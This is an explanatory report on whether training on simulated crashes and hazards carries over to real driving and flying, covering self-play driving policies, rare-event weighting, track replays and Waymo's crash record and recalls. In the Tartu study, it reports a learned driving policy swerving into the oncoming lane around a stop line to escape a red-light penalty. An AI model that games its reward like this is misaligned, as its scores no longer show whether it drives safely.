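American Airlines' upset course took pilots close to a stall but never into one, because its simulators could not replicate a full stall. A training simulator calculates the forces on an aircraft from the manufacturer's data tables, which are most reliable for normal flight. In a stall, the airflow separates from the wings unevenly and keeps changing, so one wing may drop without warning and the controls may respond differently. Manufacturers have little data from real stalls to add to the tables.

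Pilots could therefore practise responding to a stall warning, but not what to do if they missed it. Training left this out because simulators did not reproduce stalls accurately. Adding stalls to the exercises without improving the simulators would have made matters worse if the simulated aircraft recovered more easily than a real one.

The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) introduced technical standards for simulating full stalls and the stick pusher, a device that automatically lowers the nose near a stall. The rule also covers upset recovery and flight in icing conditions. A separate 2013 FAA rule requires airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets.

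The FAA's *FSTD Directive 2* requires fewer objective stall tests for simulators that first qualified before 31 May 2016 than for newer ones. The older simulators need these tests only for wings-level stalls in a climb and in an approach or landing. Because they don't need them for stalls in turns or at high cruising altitude, they can meet the standard with less evidence of their accuracy in those conditions. The Flight Safety Foundation still considers simulators not fully adequate for upset training, and notes that the FAA warns against using one that responds differently from the aircraft.

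More accurate stall models should give pilots less to unlearn, but meeting a technical standard does not show that pilots recover better. The Bonanza experiment does not show whether they do, because it tested upsets in a light aircraft after practice on a desktop program. A direct test would be too dangerous, because pilots trained with an old stall model and pilots trained with a new one would both have to recover a real airliner from a stall. Researchers can test the pilots in another simulator instead, but the result then depends on how accurately that simulator models a stall.

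## Driving policies trained and tested on simulated crashes

Researchers can't test driving policies in real crashes, just as they can't test pilots in real airliner stalls, so they usually test the policies in a second simulator. Several teams have published details of their crash penalties, simulated traffic and collision counts, and a few have compared failures in simulation with a real car's behavior on a test track.

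### GIGAFLOW: learning to drive among copies of itself

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without any recorded human driving. In self-play, one policy controls all the road users and learns from the experience of each. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users who start at random points on one of eight maps and try to reach random destinations. Dangerous situations arise unscripted when many road users want the same piece of road.

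The policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so it never has to interpret a camera image. When a road user hits another, its reward for that step includes the penalty

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|)$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 3, drawn at random for each road user. Reaching a destination earns 1 point. In a crash at 15 m per second (54 km/h), the most cautious driver loses 4.5 points and the most careless loses 1.5. In a bump at 1 m per second, the careless driver loses only 0.1.

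The penalties for leaving the road, running a red light and braking harshly vary in the same way. Each road user receives its own penalty weights but not those of its neighbours, so the policy has to drive without knowing how strongly others avoid crashes. The team also randomized the vehicles' length, from 0.8 to 7 m, and their response to the throttle and steering, from 80% to 125% of normal. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy learns from encountering these faulty drivers, but the team excluded the faulty drivers' own experience from training.

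GIGAFLOW detects collisions without calculating the impact, so it is unaffected by the poor impact physics found in other simulators. It also caps braking and cornering forces, and its cars always follow the path their steering allows, so a policy never encounters a skid during training.

One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on eight graphics processors and costs about $8,000. Most of the driving is uneventful, so the program discards about 80% of the steps and keeps the ones the policy can learn most from.

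### Three million kilometres between incidents

After training, the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and one crash of any reported kind per 24,800 km for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

The simulated figure comes from much easier conditions. All 50 drivers in each test world were copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The team removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, restored normal traffic lights and had each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The cars also made 15 decisions per second, compared with about three in training.

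The policy did worse among drivers it had not trained with. In 44,097 eight-second traffic scenes in Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions. By the team's own analysis, most were unavoidable, because another simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision under way. Five were avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one every 20 hours over 98 hours of driving. In self-play, the policy drove nearly 8,000 times as long between collisions.

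The two figures measure different things. The recorded scenes probably contain more difficult moments per hour than ordinary driving, and errors in the recordings contributed to some of the five collisions. Still, the gap suggests that a policy can avoid copies of itself unusually easily, as was true of the racing drones that trained together. *SPACeR* (2025) considers this one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximizes reward may drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

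### From self-play to real cars

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. They wrote that nobody could make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until someone had applied transfer methods. There appears to be no published road test of their GIGAFLOW policy, but other groups have adopted the approach.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to build a similar system that they could eventually run on a real car in their city, and reported the results in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, then tested them in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with more complex vehicle physics. The policy that was better at avoiding collisions scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on three sets of routes, whereas GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99.

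Its collision record was much closer to GIGAFLOW's, with 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision across all the routes. The low scores came mainly from wrong turns and from running stop signs and red lights. Some of the red-light violations came from a flaw in the training simulator. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to avoid the penalty by swerving around the line into the oncoming lane.

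Simulator fidelity affected transfer even from one simulator to another. In early training, the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the team added a limit on tyre grip. They also varied the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the values in the policy's input. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents another self-play simulator, notes that randomization helps but does not fully close the gap in tyre friction and suspension.

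The number of training maps also has a large effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play policies trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 43% of simulated tests. The rate fell to 29% with 100 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000, but did not fall further with 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 100-map training cut the rate from 29% to 17%.

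*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's self-driving team, describes a policy that the company has put on real roads. The policy learned by trial and error in simulated scenes taken from driving logs, without imitating the human drivers. A crash ended the run and carried a penalty. For the road version, the team enabled self-play because replayed or rule-based traffic does not respond to a car as real drivers do. They also randomized the simulator heavily and mixed in the imperfect output of real sensors.

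The policy then controlled a small fleet of cars, including on a crowded city road. This is evidence that a self-play policy can drive in real traffic. But the report omits the distance driven and the number of crashes and human interventions, so readers can't calculate how well crash avoidance transferred.

PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also uses self-play. Its learned policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. A good safety record would reflect the whole system, so it would be hard to tell how many crashes the learned policy had avoided by itself.

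### Adding collision penalties to human driving

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from the robotaxi company Waymo, combined examples of human driving with simulated penalties. It started from more than 160,000 km of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Human driving data contains few crashes or near-crashes, so a policy that only copies it gets little practice at dangerous moments and no explicit signal that collisions are bad.

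The team therefore trained one policy on two objectives at once. It gained by choosing the actions that the recorded driver had chosen, and lost reward in simulation for getting too close to other road users or the edge of the road. The collision part of the reward was

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\;0)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. The penalty begins at 1 m and grows to 1 point at contact, so the policy can learn from near misses as well as crashes. This graded version led to fewer failures than a plain penalty of 1 for each safety event.

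To find hard segments, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss if an existing Waymo planner drove them again in simulation. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within the ten seconds.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
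|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method, but across all segments combined it had no advantage. It also covered less ground, so slower driving may explain some of the safety gain. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

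These rates are weak evidence of real crash rates. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so when the policy slowed its car, a replayed car could hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method, and 15 were of this kind. They did not test the policies on real cars.

### Oversampling rare hazards and correcting for it

Training mostly on hard segments is a form of oversampling, in which engineers make a rare event more common in the simulator than it is on the road. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in 1 of 100,000 real driving episodes, and engineers include this event in 1 of every 10 simulated episodes. The policy gets plenty of practice, but its average results are for a world where the event is 10,000 times as common as it really is.

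The correction is to weight each episode by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency:

$$w_{\text{child}}=\frac{1/100{,}000}{1/10}=0.0001\qquad w_{\text{no child}}=\frac{99{,}999/100{,}000}{9/10}\approx 1.11$$

Suppose the policy hits the child in 20% of the episodes that include one and never crashes otherwise. Of 1,000 simulated episodes, 100 include a child and 20 end in a crash. The crash rate appears to be 2% until each crash is weighted by 0.0001, which gives 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 2 in a million, the correct rate for the road. Without oversampling, the engineers would have needed about 10 million episodes to see 20 crashes.

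Leaving out the weights also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 10,000 points, and driving very slowly past every parked van prevents these crashes but adds a penalty of 1 point per episode for lost time.

| | Crash chance at normal speed | Expected loss from crashes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, unweighted | 2% | 200 points | Creep past every van |
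| Simulator, weighted | 0.0002% | 0.02 points | Drive at normal speed |

Training without the weights has nearly the same effect as multiplying the crash penalty by 11,000. Some designers may want a car that cautious around children, and they can get it by raising the penalty. Others can then see and question that choice, which would be hidden if the designers left out the weights instead.

The correction matters most when the policy has to act before it can detect the hazard. Once the child is visible, the policy should brake however rare such children are, and oversampling only gives it more practice at braking. A car can likewise stop for floodwater it sees on a straight road without knowing how common floods are, but its speed into a blind bend should depend on how often the road beyond is flooded.

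A result from the Waymo study is consistent with this. Lu and colleagues do not describe any frequency correction, and policies from all four methods drove a shorter distance after training on the hardest 10% of segments than after training on all of them. The combined method fell from 95% of the human distance to 88%, but its results varied so much between training runs that the drop could be due to chance.

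GIGAFLOW's filter also concentrates training on unusual moments, but correcting for this is less necessary. The filter discards steps where the policy's action turned out about as well as expected, which would hardly have changed the policy anyway.

The real frequency has to be measured in real driving, because the designer chose the simulated one. If children actually run out in 3 of 100,000 episodes, a weight of 0.0001 makes the estimated crash rate a third of the true rate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Measuring the frequency of such a rare event takes a lot of data. If the true frequency is 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 recorded episodes will contain no cases.

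Real recordings also leave out most of the worst outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Recordings can therefore be used to estimate how often children run out, but are much less useful for estimating how often a policy would hit one. The 20% in the example has to come from the simulator. If the simulated brakes are too good and the true figure is 60%, weighting will not correct the error.

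### Traffic that learns to cause trouble

Engineers can also oversample dangerous behaviour by other drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create adversarial simulated drivers that challenge the car under test. They claim this greatly speeds up safety testing. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning methods can actively expose a self-driving car's failures.

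Adversarial drivers can greatly speed up testing. Suppose a human driver would cut in at a particular moment once in 10,000 times, and an adversarial driver does so half the time. The test then contains 5,000 times as many cut-ins, so engineers must weight each one by 0.0002 to estimate a real crash rate. If a crash requires two equally unlikely manoeuvres of this kind, the weights multiply to 0.00000004.

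Errors multiply in the same way, so if the traffic model makes both manoeuvres half as likely as they really are, the estimated risk is a quarter of the true one. Without weights, adversarial traffic is still useful for finding faults, but its crash count does not show how often crashes happen on ordinary roads. It finds only the faults that its permitted manoeuvres can provoke.

### Replaying simulated failures with a real car

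All of these methods depend on simulated crashes predicting real ones. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used an existing self-driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.5, rather than training a policy on simulated crashes. They found situations in which it failed in simulation and recreated them on a test track in California.

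The team scanned the track to build a detailed virtual copy. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre, or about 40 cm in front of the bumper.

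About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases from the full set and recreated them in a total of 23 runs with a real Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Two of the seven were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but close to unsafe, and two were comfortably safe.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
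|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but near unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Comfortably safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulator's warnings were correct in 5 of 8 runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and its "safe" results were correct in 14 of 15. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, agreement this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the 23 runs were repeats of only seven cases, all at one junction, so they are weaker evidence than 23 independent runs would be.

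The 93% figure also comes from only 15 runs. With one of them unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The unsafe run was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, measured centre to centre, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 m.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Real runs of the same case differed widely. In five runs of one near-unsafe case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Part of this variation came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person had to trigger it when a timer ran out. Errors in satellite positioning could also shift the car's starting point.

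To separate these problems from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues measured the pedestrian's actual movements in four track runs and used them to simulate each run again five times. The paths looked similar, but the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. Differences in the simulated laser scans and in computer speed may also have contributed. Repeated simulations of the same run also produced different paths, because the timing of Apollo's calculations varied.

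The team measured the mismatch by the largest deviation between two paths in either space or time. This deviation was 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds) between the track and the simulator, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was realistic enough to find useful tests but not to guarantee safety on the road.

Recordings of Apollo's internal calculations suggested why the six real runs were unsafe. In four, the planning software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and driving ahead. In one, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the run that ended in a collision, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator that supplies perfect positions, as GIGAFLOW nearly does, could reproduce the planning failures but not the detection failure.

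Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Researchers can check only a tiny fraction of their simulated crashes on a track, so their choice of cases matters a great deal.

### Newer tests with real vehicles

Recent work has started to run simulator-trained policies on full-size vehicles, although this is still rare. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports a policy trained in CARLA that drove a full-size car without further training. According to the paper, most such policies cannot transfer directly to a real car because they rely on information only a simulator can supply, such as a perfect overhead view, and because their commands are suited to the simulated car's controls.

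*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses a newer kind of simulator, a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a traffic scene will continue. The researchers gave two leading models dashcam footage from just before real accidents, and the models failed systematically. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of crashes in the training data. A policy that practises in such a model could learn that dangerous manoeuvres usually end well. The researchers built a model meant to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, and used it to choose actions for a research van in staged pedestrian crossings.

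A third approach generates the missing dangerous events and trains on them. The blogger kashyap7x describes World Engine, which rebuilds real scenes in 3D, adds rare events such as cut-ins and near misses, and uses them to improve a policy that first learned from human driving. The improved policy drove 200 km on real roads, which is far too short a distance to measure a crash rate. A policy that crashed ten times as often as San Francisco's ride-hail drivers would still have a 92% chance of driving 200 km without a crash.

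## Waymo's robotaxis: simulated hazards and the road record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven enough on real roads for researchers to measure its crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver, and its software had driven much further in simulation. This record is probably the largest body of evidence on whether a system that practises on simulated hazards avoids real ones. It is hard to interpret because Waymo publishes few details of its training, and because simulation is only one of several things that keep its cars from crashing.

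### Simulated traffic that reacts

In Waymo's 2022 training study, the surrounding traffic could not react to the car the policy was driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a newer method, closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles respond to what the Waymo car does, such as braking to let an aggressive driver cut in. The company says this makes techniques such as reinforcement learning possible, but it does not give the penalties it uses for crashes or say how much of the driving software it trains with reinforcement learning.

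Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company says they have driven tens of billions in simulation. Engineers can't review all of this, so an AI system called the Waymo Critic searches both kinds of driving for mistakes, from unsafe manoeuvres and traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and the engineers concentrate on the most difficult cases. Waymo argues that without a good critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". However, the Critic can only flag behaviour that it has learned to recognize as bad. If it classed slowing down for standing water as good driving, it would not flag a simulated car that drove slowly into a flood.

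### The World Model and its flooded street

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the World Model, a neural network that generates simulated scenes. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge variety of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and Waymo's cars rely on it heavily.

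Engineers can steer the simulated car differently from the real one, rearrange the road and its traffic, or describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. The World Model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

This is mainly a way to improve coverage. A simulator that learns only from a fleet's own recordings has little data on events the fleet has never encountered, but Genie's training videos include many of them. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

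The World Model's fidelity is harder to judge because the announcement includes example scenes but no measurements of how often the model correctly predicts what happens next. Two other simulators of this kind failed when researchers gave them footage from just before real accidents.

A flood is an especially demanding test because the danger depends on the water's depth, and from above, 10 cm of muddy water looks much like 60 cm. A watertight two-tonne car with an 8 m² underside floats once the water rises 25 cm above its underside, because it then displaces two tonnes of water. A generated flood could look realistic in every frame and still train the driving software to treat deep water as safe, if the simulated car drove through it unharmed.

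Waymo does not say whether it used the flooded cul-de-sac to train its driving software, to test it, or only to demonstrate the World Model.

### A second system that checks each path

In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo describes a separate validation layer on board the car that checks every path the driving software proposes. The layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says it added the layer because engineers struggle to understand the decisions of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so it doesn't rely only on fixed rules.

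The layer makes it harder to judge the driving policy from the road record. Suppose one policy proposes a dangerous path every 100,000 miles and the layer misses 1% of them. Another policy proposes one every million miles, but its layer misses 10%. Both cars would follow a dangerous path once every 10 million miles, so their road records would look the same even though the second policy proposes dangerous paths a tenth as often.

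The calculation also assumes that the layer's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. If both systems misjudge the depth of a flood from the same sensor readings, the layer will approve the policy's mistake. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say whether it makes its own estimate of the scene.

### The insurance institute's crash count

The main outside estimate of Waymo's crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

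Raw crash counts would have made the robotaxis look much worse. For most of the study period, their operators had to report almost any physical contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. By contrast, human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

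Teoh's team therefore began with 1,692 federal records from all robotaxi companies and merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or had a human driver at the controls. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case where they did not. They judged 22% of the incidents to be reportable, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

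The team acknowledges that these judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to account for the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The researchers counted 64, so they would have had to overlook about 140. Chance does not explain the difference either. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

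The study has other limits. Its mileage figures come from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing, so the team could not calculate their crash rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The team also left freeways out of the human figures, so the comparison is fair but does not cover fast roads. The newspaper adds that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. This could account for part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that the study also found.

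### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers and updates it regularly. The September 2026 version covers more than five times as many miles as the institute's study. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes of the more serious kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%.

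Waymo counts its own crashes using its reports to NHTSA and estimates the human crash rate from police records. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so that it does not compare robotaxis in a busy centre with people driving in quiet suburbs.

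| City | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | – | 87% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Teoh's team had data from few miles in Austin, so the 4% increase there means little. In San Francisco, the institute used human crash rates for the whole urban area, including suburbs, and counted crashes without injuries. Either choice could make Waymo's advantage look smaller and help explain the gap there, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

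Waymo has an interest in a good result, but it lists the federal report behind each crash it counts, so others can check its work. The institute also reached a similar overall conclusion by a different method. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's mileage and on human crash rates for ordinary streets. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

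Crash types are better evidence about avoidance than the totals are. According to Waymo, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Teoh's team separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other, and found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

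The largest reductions are therefore in crashes that depend most on the car's own driving. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars avoid common hazards well. But some of their advantage over human drivers comes from never being drunk, sleepy or distracted, and they would have that advantage even without training on simulated collisions.

### The car that slowed for a flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

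Waymo said that a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on a faster road. Because the car detected the water, the defect points to a problem with how it decided to respond. Perception may also have contributed, since the car could have detected the water but misjudged its depth or current.

Slowing down is sensible in a puddle, but it does not help in water deep enough to carry the car away. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind. Suppose the software counts being swept away as a loss of 1,000 points, stopping on a fast road as a loss of 5, and stopping on a quiet street as a loss of 1. It should then stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 0.5% on a fast road or 0.1% on a quiet street.

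| Road | Cost of stopping | Stop if the chance of deep water exceeds | Decision at an estimated 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 point | 0.1% | Stop |
| Fast road | 5 points | 0.5% | Slow down and drive on |

A car with these settings would stop for water on a quiet street but drive into the same water on a fast road. The 0.3% estimate might be reasonable on most days, when nearly all the water on roads is shallow, but far too low after a storm. Waymo has not said that its software works this way. But the example shows how a car could fail only on faster roads, as the recall report describes, and why a car that stops for floodwater in a cul-de-sac might not stop for it on a 40 mph road.

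It is unclear whether the San Antonio case was a failure to transfer avoidance learned in simulation. The recall report's field for the cause of the defect is blank, and neither the report nor the World Model announcement includes whether the software had trained on floods on fast roads. The problem was coverage if it had not, or fidelity if it had trained on floods that simulated cars could drive through. Engineers may instead have set the rule for stopping themselves, in which case the failure may have had little to do with learning. The case does show that being able to simulate a hazard is not enough to avoid it, since Waymo could generate a flooded street in February and its car still drove into a flood in April.

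On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. It covered 3,791 vehicles because every car capable of driving without a human had the same problem.

The restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but they do not improve how it decides what to do when it encounters one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

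### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with roadworks on freeways. The first incidents were in April 2026, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes.

The report gives two reasons, which may have acted together: the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason matters for training because avoiding one danger can lead a car into another. More simulated practice at avoiding those other hazards would not fix this, and could make it worse if the training did not also include construction zones.

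| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars enter closed freeway sections in Phoenix | Waymo limits freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, then recalls 3,871 vehicles in June |
| June 16 to 29 | – | Waymo updates the software and starts to resume freeway driving on June 25 |
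| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | – |
| November 9 | Three more incidents | California bars Waymo from its freeways from November 11, and Waymo halts freeway driving nationwide |
| November 19 | – | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles |

The June update was a real change to the software, unlike the interim remedy for floods. It made the car better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

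The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes its incident counts for October and November from the new recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three cars that entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, apparently the incidents of November 9. That week, another Waymo car seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them.

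California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed earlier corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, though it reported no collisions or injuries in the California incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). It had allowed its cars on freeways in 5 of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

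The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. To find out, researchers would need to compare incidents per freeway mile before and after the update, but the reports do not include freeway mileage. The recalled fleet also grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each car had become safer. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

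Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer, then had its view of the officer briefly blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language models help the car to understand. In this collision, the car apparently understood the signal but did not keep obeying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall.

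An earlier software fix is also in doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo installed it.

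### Why the crash figures miss these failures

These failures hardly affect Waymo's crash statistics. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, and the human benchmarks exclude freeways. The San Antonio flood was a single event in 271 million miles. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle a rare hazard so badly that a regulator bans the fleet from some roads.

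The incidents also show that a fleet's miles are not independent trials. All 13 spring incidents on freeways happened on three days, seven of them on a single day. Cars with the same software tend to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas human drivers at the same closure would notice different things and make different decisions. The usual confidence bounds can therefore understate the risk from a hazard that many cars could meet at once, such as a citywide flood. Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo can restrict or update every car as soon as a problem appears in one.

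### How much of the record is due to simulation

Waymo's low crash rate does not show how much its simulated practice helps, because other factors could also explain it. Its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, so one type of sensor can detect what another misses. Detailed maps give them information about each road in advance, the validation layer checks their plans, and remote staff can assist them. Engineers also learn from real driving, which reveals problems nobody had thought to simulate.

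Operating restrictions also contribute to the difference in crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers. If Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that may flood, they will have fewer accidents in floods even if the software has not learned to handle water. The human crash figures include people who drove in the same storms. Floods are too rare for this to explain much of the overall difference, but it matters a great deal for judging how well the cars avoid floods.

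The most direct way to measure the effect of simulation would be to run a second fleet whose software had never been trained on simulated hazards, but no company could justify such an experiment. If the second fleet had twice Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 35 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Over that distance, the second fleet would have more than 20 additional injury crashes. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take roughly 2 billion miles per fleet.

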